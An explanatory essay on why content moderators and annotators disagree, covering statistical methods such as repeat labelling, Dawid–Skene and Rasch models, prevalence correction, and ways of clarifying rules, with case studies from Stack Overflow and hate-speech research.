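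But stable judgments can also be wrong. A moderator who doesn't know that a word is a slur will approve it every time, however carefully they read. This mistake looks like a difference of judgment until someone explains the word.

### Asking the same person twice

The most direct way to measure occasion noise is repeat labelling, in which a reviewer gets the same case again once they are unlikely to remember it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that repeat labelling is especially useful for hate speech, because people should agree with themselves even when they are expected to disagree with each other. Its researchers knew of no earlier hate speech dataset that had used the method.

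Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeat labels to estimate how many votes are mistakes. They start from the primary label, the one a person would give most often if asked about the same case many times. The flip rate, p, is the chance that any one answer differs from it. With two options, a person's two answers match if neither is flipped, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are, which has probability p². The chance r that the person contradicts themselves is therefore

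r = 1 − (1 − p)² − p² = 2p − 2p²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

When r is small, p is about half of it, since a contradiction usually means that one of the two answers was flipped.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to the version of Civil Comments that Jigsaw released for a machine-learning competition. It contains 100,696 repeat annotations, but few annotators rated any comment more than twice, so the researchers pooled comments whose share of toxic votes fell within the same five-percentage-point band. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time (r = 0.291), which gives a flip rate of 0.176.

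The next step is to correct the vote. The observed share of "toxic" votes, s, comes from people whose primary label is "toxic" and who didn't flip, plus people whose primary label is "not toxic" and who did. If s* is the share whose primary label is "toxic", then s = (1 − p)s* + p(1 − s*), and so

s* = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, the corrected share of "toxic" votes is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 0.65. Removing the estimated mistakes increases the majority from 60% to about 65%, but about a third of the annotators still disagree with it.

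The paper gives different figures for this example: 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% non-primary. The 18% is the flip rate, which the researchers keep as a separate share. The other two figures are the 65 and 35 scaled down to fit the remaining 82%. When the researchers draw test-set labels from this distribution, they discard any draw that lands in the 18%, so the odds of toxic to non-toxic are still 65 to 35.

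The same approach applies to the eight-to-two vote. The table shows three situations that would each produce an 80–20 split in a large group, and how often reviewers in each would contradict themselves if asked again.

| What lies behind the 80–20 split | Flip rate | Division of primary labels | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees but often slips | 0.20 | 100–0 | 32% |
| Some slips, some real disagreement | 0.10 | 87.5–12.5 | 18% |
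| Nobody slips | 0 | 80–20 | 0% |

A moderation team could apply this reasoning to a whole queue. If all its moderators had the same primary label for every comment, two moderators would disagree as often as one moderator contradicts themselves, a rate we can call r. Any disagreement beyond that must come from stable differences between moderators. If pairs of moderators disagree at rate D, the share of pairs with different primary labels is (D − r) / (1 − 2r).

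The science moderators whom Lucas and colleagues studied disagreed on 23% of comments. If they had also labelled some comments twice and contradicted themselves on 10%, the share of pairs with really different views would be (0.23 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20), or about 16%. But a flip rate of 13%, meaning the chance that any one label departs from the moderator's own usual view, would produce the whole 23% without any difference of judgment. Gordon and colleagues estimated an average flip rate of 12% for the crowd annotators in the Jigsaw data. Trained moderators are probably steadier, but the 23% alone doesn't rule out a team that agrees on everything and makes frequent slips.

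A team would not need many repeats to estimate the flip rate. If it slipped 200 old cases back into its queue and moderators contradicted themselves on 20% of them, the estimated flip rate would be about 11%, with a margin of error from roughly 8% to 15%.

Gordon and colleagues checked their estimates on 2,662 cases where an annotator had rated the same comment at least three times. Taking each person's most common answer as the primary label, they found an average flip rate of 10.1%, close to the 11.2% from their pooled method. The correction also brought the distribution of votes closer to the distribution of primary labels. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between the two, fell from 0.66 to 0.38, which still left more than half of the distance.

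The formula for p assumes that a person's two answers are independent, so someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem steadier than they are. It also assumes that everyone in a band flips equally often. Suppose half the reviewers never flip and the other half are so torn that they answer at random. Across the whole group, reviewers contradict themselves 25% of the time on average, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 15%, although the true average is 25%. The idea of a primary label also fits torn reviewers badly because, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, such a person might accept either decision.

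The correction can also erase a small minority's view. If the flip rate is higher than the minority's share of the vote, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replace with zero. A lone dissenter's answer can therefore be lost, as in a majority vote, even if that person would give the same answer every time.

For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues propose predicting each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators and treating the prediction errors as flips. This is much less reliable than using repeats. On the Jigsaw data it gave an average flip rate of 16% instead of 12%, and on a dataset of adult-content ratings it gave 23% instead of 5%. The researchers note that the method handles outliers badly. People with consistent but unusual views are hard to predict from others' answers, so the method counts their sincere judgments as flips.

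### Estimating each reviewer's reliability

Large platforms can do without repeats if enough reviewers label overlapping sets of cases. A statistical model can then estimate each reviewer's reliability from how often they agree with the others. Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979, and *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes its form for two options. The model estimates the share of cases that are violations, along with each reviewer's sensitivity (the share of violations they flag) and specificity (the share of permitted posts they leave alone).

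Since nobody knows the true labels, the model has to estimate them together with the reviewers' reliability. It can start by treating the majority labels as true and calculating each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity against them. It then uses these figures to calculate the probability that each case is a violation, giving more weight to reliable reviewers. It updates the reliability figures using these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

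The model's result can contradict the majority vote. Suppose 20% of the posts in a queue are violations. Reviewer A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.7. A votes to remove a post, and B and C vote to keep it. If the post is a violation, the chance of these votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.152. If it is permitted, the chance is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.0245. The votes are therefore 6.2 times as likely if the post is a violation. This raises the odds of a violation from 1:4 to about 1.55:1, which is a probability of 61%.

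Facebook built a system called CLARA on this idea (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020, *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*). It takes a set of items, the reviewers' labels for each and, optionally, classifier scores. It then estimates how common each type of label is, each reviewer's typical errors, and the true label of each item, with a level of certainty. If the certainty is too low, Facebook asks for another review. The researchers report that CLARA saved up to 20% of reviews in actual use, compared with majority voting.

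This is evidence from a working platform, which is rare in this field, but it mainly concerns cost. The company's accuracy results in the same announcement came from simulated mistakes and simulated correct answers. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) also reports that the system estimates violation rates without bias even when reviewer quality changes, which can only hold if each item has one true answer. The researchers write in their announcement that inconsistency can result from "subjectivity or ambiguity of the decision guidelines" as well as from fatigue and pressure, but CLARA treats all of it as error.

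Models like this also usually assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose three reviewers each get 10% of posts wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about one post in a thousand. But if all the errors fall on the hardest fifth of posts, where each reviewer is wrong half the time, all three will be wrong about one post in 40. On those posts, a model that assumes independence will give the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

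The Facebook researchers had noticed that mistakes were more common on difficult items, and their 2022 system, Theodon, accounts for this by letting each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity vary with a classifier's score for the post. The system can then treat a reviewer as excellent on obvious cases and poor on borderline ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on public datasets, Theodon predicted true labels 1% to 4% better than earlier methods, as measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. The gain may be modest partly because each item has few labels to learn from. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, an item typically gets no more than three.

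Liu and Wang's *TrueLabel + Confusions* extends Dawid and Skene's model to diagnose how each of a group of trained, in-house judges erred, as well as to recover the right labels. This diagnosis may make it better suited to moderation teams than the original model. A team leader who learns that one moderator misses harassment and another removes too many jokes can talk to both, and may find that one of the "errors" was a reasonable reading of the rule.

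### How small error rates distort violation rates

Platforms publish estimates of prevalence, the percentage of the content users see that violates the rules. They usually have reviewers check a sample of posts. Because violations are rare, even careful reviewers can produce a badly wrong figure.

Suppose 1% of posts are violations, and reviewers catch 90% of these but wrongly flag 2% of permitted posts. Out of 10,000 posts, they flag 90 of the 100 violations and 198 of the 9,900 permitted posts. The reported rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged posts are permitted.

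The table compares single reviewers with majority votes of three reviewers who have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently.

| True violation rate | Reported by single reviewers | Reported by majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The bottom row is the realistic one, because Nguyen and colleagues write that violations often make up less than 0.1% of content. For this reason, Meta oversamples posts that a classifier rates as likely violations and then adjusts for the oversampling.

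If a platform knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct the reported figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the 1% example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.01, which is the true prevalence. But a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the platform assumes the rate is 2.5% when it is actually 2%, it will estimate a prevalence of 0.4%, less than half the true figure.

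If the false alarms are independent mistakes, a majority vote of three reviewers will remove most of them. But they may all come from a difference of judgment that the reviewers share, for example if every reviewer considers sarcasm about someone's reading habits to be harassment and the policy team does not. Three reviewers will then flag the same posts as one, and voting will not improve the estimate, because the 2.9% would accurately measure violations of the rule as the reviewers read it rather than as the policy team does.

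Language models can also label the sample, as in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). A model that wrongly flags 2% of permitted posts would inflate the estimated prevalence, just as human errors of this kind do. Running the same model three times would help less than asking three people, at least if the model makes the same mistakes each time.

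A simpler precaution is to check whether a finding holds under different ways of counting votes. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three annotators labelled tweets. They agreed much less about which were scams (an average kappa of 0.25) than about which were adult content (0.71), so the researchers repeated their comparison of removal rates for hate and scams with several definitions of a scam, from a tweet that one annotator flagged to a tweet that all three flagged.

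### Separating strictness from severity

Dawid and Skene's model counts a strict moderator's extra removals as errors. A Rasch-type model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, instead treats strictness as a trait to be measured alongside the severity of each comment. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a dataset of social media comments rated by crowd annotators, uses a model of this type to place comments on a scale. For a single decision to keep or remove, the basic form is

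log(P / (1 − P)) = severity of the comment + strictness of the moderator

P is the chance that the moderator removes the comment. An average moderator has a strictness of 0. If a comment has a severity of 0.4, a moderator with a strictness of 1 has an 80% chance of removing it, and one with a strictness of −1 has a 35% chance. The corpus's full model has more terms because annotators answered several questions about each comment.

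The advantage of modeling strictness is that the same vote split can give different severity estimates depending on who voted. Suppose three strict moderators (strictness 1) vote two to one to remove one comment, and three lenient moderators (strictness −1) vote two to one to remove another. Setting P, the probability of a vote to remove, to two thirds and solving for severity gives −0.3 for the first comment and 1.7 for the second. An average moderator would have a 42% chance of removing the first and an 84% chance of removing the second, even though both would get the same majority label.

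To estimate how strict each moderator is, a team needs moderators whose cases overlap or who get cases at random. Otherwise, a moderator who handles the worst reports will look strict. With random assignment, the team can compare moderators' removal rates even if the log has only one decision per case. Level noise, meaning differences in moderators' overall strictness, is the only kind of inconsistency the team can detect from such a log. This comparison doesn't work for volunteers who pick their own cases from a queue, because their cases aren't assigned at random.

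The basic model cannot represent pattern noise because it assumes that all moderators would rank comments in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. It gives a moderator who is strict about condescension and lenient about swearing a single average strictness, which doesn't accurately describe how they judge either.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller model that includes the difficulty of an item, a moderator's general tendencies, that moderator's stable reading of that item, and the momentary effects of fatigue or distraction. The last three correspond closely to level, pattern and occasion noise, respectively. If each moderator labels each item only once, the data can't separate a stable reading from the effects of fatigue or distraction, so the model needs repeat labels or something equivalent.

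### Asking reviewers about their own decisions

Chew and colleagues tested their framework on a dataset that has such a substitute. Four annotators labelled 500 language-inference items and wrote down a reason for each label. Two months later, they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. An annotator who rejected their own earlier answer had made a mistake by their own standard.

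In the fitted model, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own answers. The rate varied from around 2% for a fairly steady annotator to around 21% for a fairly unsteady one, although four people are too few to measure this variation well. On ambiguous items, the odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that they later rejected their own answer were about a third lower. The ninefold difference is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items.

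Chew and colleagues also found that some annotators were consistently more willing to accept one colleague's reasoning than another's. This suggests shared ways of reading, but the researchers caution that a shared shortcut or similar training could produce the same pattern.

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, asked annotators to explain their disagreements more directly. Their dataset consists of Reddit comments shown within their threads, and three annotators per language recorded what each comment implied, including whom it was about and whether the implication was negative. For some of the English comments, the annotators then went back over their answers with their colleagues' answers in view. They corrected their own errors and sorted the disagreements into five categories:

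- error: at least one annotator made a mistake
- orthogonal: the answers differ but are all correct
- conditional: the disagreement follows from an earlier one
- subjective: the annotators see the comment differently but accept each other's answers as valid
- disjunct: none of the other categories fits, usually because an annotator fundamentally rejects another's reading

The causes of disagreement depended heavily on the question. When annotators recorded whether an implication was positive, neutral or negative, all three agreed on 55% of comments. Errors explained the disagreement on another 21%, and purely subjective differences explained only 4%. When they recorded whether the implication was about the past, present or future, all three agreed on just 34% of comments. Errors explained the disagreement on another 4%, orthogonal answers 34% and subjective differences 19%. On any single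 question, at most 9% of comments were purely disjunct.

The orthogonal category doesn't apply to votes to keep or remove a comment, since a comment can't be both kept and removed, but it does apply to moderators' reasons. One moderator may remove a comment for rudeness and another for being off topic, and both may be right. If the log records the rule each one cited, they will appear to disagree even though they made the same decision.

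Schouten and colleagues conclude that their data is of high quality, but their analysis covers only 47 of the 499 English comments. The annotators had already agreed on whether each of these comments had a toxic implication, so the results show why people interpret a toxic comment differently, not why they disagree about whether it is toxic. The annotators could also see each other's answers while deciding what counted as an error. Someone who is outnumbered may decide that they made a mistake, and someone who respects a colleague may be reluctant to call that colleague's answer wrong. The annotators in Chew and colleagues' data didn't know whose answers they were judging, which is a better safeguard.

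### The consistent dissenter

Perhaps the most important difference between these methods is how they treat a moderator who sincerely and consistently disagrees with the rest of the team. Suppose six moderators review the same 1,000 comments. They agree that 100 are violations and 800 are fine. The other 100 are sarcastic, and one moderator, Robin, removes all of them while the other five keep them all.

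Repeat labelling would show that Robin labels the same comments the same way each time, so the disagreement is real. A Rasch-type model would rate Robin as somewhat strict in general and wrongly predict extra removals of comments unrelated to sarcasm. Dawid and Skene's model would classify the sarcastic comments as permitted and half of Robin's 200 removals as mistakes. If Robin alone later reviewed and removed a new comment, the model would put the chance that it was a violation at 50%, even if it was an obvious threat, because the model doesn't use the comment's text. Robin would look unreliable even if the written rule forbids sarcasm at other users' expense, in which case Robin is the only moderator applying it correctly.

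Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found that this happens with real data. They tested three common ways of scoring crowd annotators: MACE (which is related to Dawid and Skene's model), CrowdTruth (which scores agreement but allows for ambiguous items), and the average kappa between an annotator and everyone else. They needed datasets in which the original researchers had identified spammers (people who answer without doing the task) and kept their answers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. One contains judgments of harmful language by 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers, and the other is a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers.

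The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. On the survey, none of them classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa helped slightly if the researchers removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. With every method, removing more than about 5% moved the average label further from the genuine annotators' average. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest, even though it allows for ambiguity.

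Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from genuine annotators. Those who did stand out were less random than other people and tended to give the same answer to everything. If most items are harmless, someone who always answers "no" usually agrees with the majority, so a score based on agreement can rank them above a thoughtful dissenter.

Repeat labelling can't catch someone who always clicks "keep" either, because they never contradict themselves. Volunteer moderators have little reason to do this, but an employed reviewer with a quota might. If a team suspects this is happening, it could include some obvious violations among the repeated cases and ask for a sentence of explanation with each decision. Robin could explain what is wrong with a sarcastic comment, while someone who clicks "keep" on everything would struggle to explain why they approved a threat.

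## What disagreement shows about unclear rules

Nobody can tell from a rule as short as "Don't be rude to other users" whether Robin or the other five moderators are right about sarcasm. A team that suspects its rule is causing a disagreement can rewrite the rule and check whether the disagreement goes away.

### Repairing a rule step by step

The team first needs cases that more than one moderator has decided independently. Suppose pairs of moderators review 300 reported comments and disagree on 60. For each decision, the moderators note which words in the rule they relied on or what they found unclear. Without these notes, the team would know that moderators disagree about the rule but not which part of it was causing the disagreement.

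The next step is to sort the 60 disputes by cause. In 12 of them, one moderator looked again and withdrew the decision, so these were slips. Of the rest, 26 are about sarcasm towards another user, 14 are about swearing that isn't aimed at anyone, and 8 are about insults to politicians, who may or may not count as "other users".

The team then decides how to treat each group and writes that into the rule: "Don't insult other users. Sarcasm about what someone has read or understood counts as an insult. Swearing at nobody in particular doesn't." Finally, moderators label new comments of the same kinds, with some pairs using the old rule and others the new one. The table gives invented results.

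| Point in dispute | Pairs that disagreed, old rule | Pairs that disagreed, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm about another user | 42% | 11% |
| Swearing aimed at nobody | 35% | 8% |
| Insults to politicians | 30% | 31% |

The new sentences have removed most of the split on sarcasm and swearing. They have not reduced it on insults to politicians, which the team forgot to address. If the split on sarcasm had stayed at 42%, either the new wording would also be unclear or the moderators would be disagreeing for some other reason.

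The team needs some pairs of moderators to keep using the old rule because pairs tend to disagree less on disputed comments the second time, even if the rule hasn't changed. Suppose moderators are evenly divided on 100 of 1,000 comments, and each has a 5% chance of giving an unusual answer on each of the other 900, which are easy. Pairs will disagree on about 136 comments, including 86 of the easy ones. If new pairs label those 136 under the same rule, they will disagree on only about 33. A team that had rewritten the rule in the meantime might think the new wording had resolved three quarters of the disagreements, even if it had made no difference.

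A language model can take the place of one of the moderators. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure in which policy experts label a small set of examples, and the model labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then examine the mismatches, ask the model for its reasoning, clarify any ambiguous definitions and repeat the process. This is much quicker than collecting moderators' votes. But a mismatch may be the model's mistake, and even when the model agrees with the experts, two moderators might still disagree.

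Rewriting a rule to fix one problem can also cause errors elsewhere. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) applied a similar loop to guidelines for marking diseases in medical texts. After the first rewrite, one type of mismatch between the model's labels and the reference labels fell from seven cases to one, but the overall gains were small and revision could still produce new errors. A moderation team should therefore recheck some cases it used to agree on, as well as the disputed ones.

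### Rude comments on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, studied a rule of this kind in 2018, when it was replacing its "Be Nice" policy with a full code of conduct. Users could already flag rude or abusive comments, but they mostly flagged the worst ones. The company wanted to know how common milder condescension, snark and sarcasm were. In Stack Overflow's *Welcome Wagon*, two employees describe asking colleagues to read comment threads and rate each comment as fine, unwelcoming or abusive. "Unwelcoming" covered anything short of flagrant abuse that would "make you think twice about participating".

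The 57 participants made 13,742 ratings of 3,992 comments. By majority vote, with ties going to the worse rating, 7.4% of the comments were unwelcoming and 0.3% were abusive. The median employee found 6.5% of comments unwelcoming, but four found none and three found more than one in five. Employees didn't all see the same comments, so chance explains some of this range. To measure agreement, the company used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works when people rate different sets of items. Alpha was 0.39, about half the 0.8 that social scientists look for.

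Stack Overflow's published examples, which combine elements of real comments, help explain why. One ends, "Please post the real code if you hope to get any help." The request is reasonable, because nobody can fix code they haven't seen, but the second half sounds sharp. A rater who focuses on the request will call the comment fine, but one who imagines receiving it as a nervous beginner may not.

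That autumn, after the new code of conduct had taken effect, the company opened the task to three more groups: moderators from Stack Overflow and its sister sites, ordinary registered users, and people who had offered to help make the site more welcoming. In all, 525 people made 253,807 ratings of 40,358 comments. Stack Overflow reports that employees rated the largest share of comments unwelcoming, followed by moderators, registered users and the people who had offered to help. The median person in the three new groups rated 3.5% of comments unwelcoming, just over half the employees' figure.

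The company invited the volunteers partly to get an outside view. It suggests that deeper involvement with the site makes people more sensitive to problems, and says the pattern held among groups that had seen the same comments. But the employees rated the comments in the summer, before the new code, and everyone else did so afterwards, so the policy change may account for some of the gap.

Agreement within the groups followed a different order, with employees agreeing most and moderators and registered users least. For a site that relies on moderators to apply its rules, the low agreement among moderators matters more than the gap between groups. It may be partly because the moderators came from different sites, each with its own customs. The volunteers agreed slightly more than the moderators did, but spot checks suggested that they had marked only the clearest examples, and a group can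 reach fairly high agreement by ignoring everything that is hard to judge.

The ratings show that "unwelcoming" meant different things to different people, but they don't show which comments need a clearer rule. The raters chose a category without giving a reason, so nobody could sort the disagreements by cause. Because different people did the ratings before and after the new code, the figures can't show whether the code reduced disagreement. To finish clarifying the rule, the company could have sorted the comments they disagreed on into types, such as remarks about the poster's competence, orders to read the documentation and complaints about wasted time. It could then have ruled on each type and had people rate new examples.

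### What the flagging model learned from

Stack Overflow planned to use parts of this dataset in machine-learning models, but the classifier it put into service in July 2019 was trained on other labels. In *The Unfriendly Robot*, Punyon and Montrose explain that they applied the label "Unfriendly" to every comment users had flagged as offensive and "NotUnfriendly" to an equal number of random comments. The panel's ratings helped persuade them that users were flagging too few comments, but neither the ratings nor the splits among raters went into the training data.

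Both kinds of label were unreliable. In the years that Punyon and Montrose analysed, users flagged 0.137% of comments and moderators accepted flags on 0.105%, so moderators rejected nearly a quarter of the flags. Yet the training set counted every flagged comment as unfriendly. The random comments also included unfriendly ones that nobody had flagged. When Punyon and Montrose looked at the classifier's apparent errors, they found examples of both problems, including flagged comments that contained little more than "Thank you".

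The classifier was still useful for proposing flags, which moderators then accepted or rejected. They accepted 44% of the first version's flags, compared with 60% of users' flags over the same period. After the classifier was retrained, they accepted 73% of its flags and 64% of users'. With the classifier's help, they removed 4.4 times as many comments as they would have from users' flags alone.

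It did much less to settle what "unfriendly" means. Moderators agreed to remove 0.78% of comments after users or the retrained classifier flagged them, while the panel rated 3.5% unfriendly. The two figures measure different things, because a flag requires a user who is busy with a programming problem to stop and report a comment, whereas the panel was told to look for unfriendliness. If readers disagree about a comment but none of them flags it, it looks the same in the flagging data as one that nobody minded. Punyon and Montrose warn against treating their result as the true rate of unfriendliness, and add that moderators sometimes accepted a flag because the comment deserved removal for another reason.

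### How much guidance closes a split

To test the effect of written guidance, Röttger and colleagues gave three groups of 20 crowd annotators 200 Twitter posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one. The first group gave personal opinions on whether each post was hateful. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and could consult detailed guidelines. The third, the control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a brief definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

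| What the annotators had | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion only | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

With detailed guidelines, two random annotators disagreed on about 6% of posts instead of 26%. Annotators had become much more consistent about which posts got which label, and they weren't simply calling nearly everything harmless. The published figures imply that the less common label still made up about 17% of the votes under the guidelines, compared with about 20% in the other two groups.

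The brief definition had no measurable effect. Annotators who were given it disagreed about broadly the same posts as annotators who gave personal opinions, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that the first group fell back on their own views.

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) found a similar result in an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*. They showed 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis to 56 internet users, of whom 25 were randomly assigned to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

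People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. They also gave the same answer about hate speech and about banning in all but 18 of 500 cases. The definition seems to have led them to treat hate speech and bannable tweets as the same thing, without helping them agree on which tweets these were.

Twitter's definition covered attacks based on characteristics such as race, national origin and religion. Refugee status wasn't on the list, so participants had to decide whether an attack on refugees was an attack on national origin. They also had to decide what counted as an attack. Ross and colleagues mention the claim that refugees "will live off our money", which is a sweeping generalisation but not obviously hate speech. Agreement was also low when six of the researchers, who knew the definitions, labelled a larger set of tweets (alpha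 was 0.38).

Ross and colleagues used a definition much like the one Röttger and colleagues gave their control group, so the two studies are consistent. Guidance probably helps when it answers the questions that the cases raise, which a single sentence can rarely do. Both experiments are limited as evidence about moderation teams. Neither used working moderators, Ross and colleagues' sample of 20 tweets is small, and Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose contested posts, where guidance had the most room to help.

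### Labelling with two wordings of one policy

Finding unclear wording in a policy usually takes labels from several people. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), who needed policies clear enough to train a model on, describe a cheaper method in *CoPE*. In this method, which they call binocular labelling, they look for ambiguity by checking whether rewording a policy changes the labels.

They first write a policy by hand. A language model then rewrites it, changing as much of the wording as possible while keeping the meaning, and a person tidies up the result. A tool built on GPT-4 labels the same posts under each version, and the team reads only the posts whose two labels differ. For each one, they keep the label that is more faithful to the original policy. They then revise that policy to remove whatever caused the confusion and repeat the process with a new paraphrase. They stop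 when the two sets of labels match with an F1 above 0.9.

Suppose the policy is "Don't be rude to other users" and the paraphrase is "Don't be hostile towards fellow members". The tool might remove "Did you even read the article, or do you just like typing?" under the original and keep it under the paraphrase, because a comment can be rude without being hostile. The team can see from the mismatch that it hasn't decided how bad a comment must be to be removed.

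An F1 of 0.9 is less strict than it may sound. If each version flags 100 posts out of 1,000 and 90 of them are the same, F1 is 0.9 and the versions disagree on 20 posts. If each flags 500, the same score allows 100 disagreements. The procedure also measures how well one automated tool agrees with itself, although the paper in one place describes the threshold as agreement among humans, so two people could still read the final policy differently.

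The method's main weakness is that it can't detect an ambiguity that both wordings share. The paraphrase "Be polite to other members", for example, would have left sarcasm as unclear as the original does. The tool might well have labeled the post the same way both times, perhaps by treating all sarcasm as rude. Nobody would then look at the post, even if the community's moderators were evenly split on it. A team could guard against this by having several moderators label a random sample of the posts whose labels match. The method can also raise false alarms when the paraphrase accidentally changes the rule's meaning.

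The resulting model did worst on harassment, with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 on the other subjects. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the cause was inconsistent data or the subject itself. They had excluded criteria that depend on an author's intentions, because these are rarely clear from text alone. That would make it hard to write a clear policy on harassment, since people often use intent to distinguish it from teasing. Reddit moderators dispute trolling and brigading unusually often, perhaps because these also depend on intent.

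### Inferring the rule each person follows

Asking annotators to explain every decision takes time, and their explanations may not match how they decided. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead infer each annotator's working policy from the labels they gave. They want to distinguish between annotators who misunderstood the task, those who read an unclear policy differently, and those who have different values.

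The method first uses AI models to identify concepts in each text, such as an insult or a mention of a weapon. It then searches for the combinations of concepts that best predict which texts a given person will call unsafe. Applied to moderation, it might find that one moderator removes any comment that mocks a user's intelligence, while another does so only if the comment also contains swearing. Their disagreements would then point to a gap in the rule, which doesn't specify whether to remove mockery without swearing.

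To test the method, the researchers told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The method identified this difference from the labels alone. Across two datasets, its simple models predicted only 71% to 83% of the labels given by five AI annotators.

Oesterling and colleagues then studied 350 conversations between people and chatbots, each rated by 123 annotators. They compared the policy inferred from each annotator's ratings with one inferred from safety experts' labels. Some annotators had marked conversations as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. The researchers class this as a misunderstanding of the instructions. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't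 clearly cover either situation, so the researchers class these cases as ambiguity.

They could draw this distinction because they knew what the instructions covered. The labels alone show only that someone follows an unusual rule. If the instructions settle the point, the annotator has probably misread them and needs training, though they may have understood the instructions and rejected them. If the instructions don't settle it, the policy needs another sentence that does. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what people disagree on but not why. They also acknowledge that ambiguity and differing values often overlap, because clarifying a policy means choosing whose view it will express. They have not yet tested whether repairing a policy with this method improves agreement.

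The method is attractive for moderation teams because it fits each person separately. In principle, it could work on a log where only one moderator labelled each comment, as long as each moderator had made many decisions. However, like comparisons of strictness, it could mislead if moderators handle different kinds of comments. Many decisions also depend on parts of the conversation that a list of concepts would miss.

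### Precise rules and discretion

If unclear rules cause disagreement, a natural goal is to write rules that cause as little of it as possible. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which borrows from the way government agencies refine vague laws, states this goal as a formula:

C* = argmin over C of [ max over s of D_C(s) + λΩ(C) ]

C is a set of rules, and s is a case people apply it to. D_C(s) is how much reasonable interpreters disagree about that case, for example when one follows the literal text and another follows its purpose. Ω(C) is a penalty for undesirable rules, such as those that are very long or depart too far from the original, and λ is the weight of that penalty. The best rules, C*, have the lowest total of disagreement and weighted penalty.

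The formula depends only on the most disputed case. A rewrite that settles 90% of a team's disputes but leaves one case evenly split does no better on the first term than the old rule. A moderation team would probably care more about the average. The formula also doesn't measure whether the answer the interpreters agree on is good. The rule "Remove every comment" would produce no disagreement, and only the penalty, or a limit on which rules are admissible, excludes it.

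Less extreme rules can have the same fault. If Stack Overflow banned a list of swear words, moderators would agree almost perfectly, but they would have to remove friendly swearing and keep "You don't understand how to use this site", a fairly typical example of the problem. Because everyone would apply the rule the same way, disagreement would no longer show that the line is in the wrong place. The site would have to learn that from complaints and appeals instead.

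Large platforms have mostly chosen precision. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that frontline reviewers at large platforms are mostly not allowed to use discretion. Policy writers therefore keep adding edge cases and instructions on when to pass a case to a specialist team. That team can consider the broader purpose of a rule but has time for only a tiny fraction of cases. Consistency matters to users, who can reasonably expect two similar posts to get the same treatment. Röttger and colleagues add that detailed guidelines let people see and challenge a platform's choices, but that writing them can exclude minority views if minority groups have no part in it.

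Detail also helped the language models that Majumdar and colleagues tested on Bluesky posts. Adding specific rules and exceptions to the basic description of each label roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and improved F1 by up to 25%. But the models saw each post without the conversation around it, and more detailed rules could not supply that context. The researchers single out the label "rude", because whether a reply is rude may depend on the thread.

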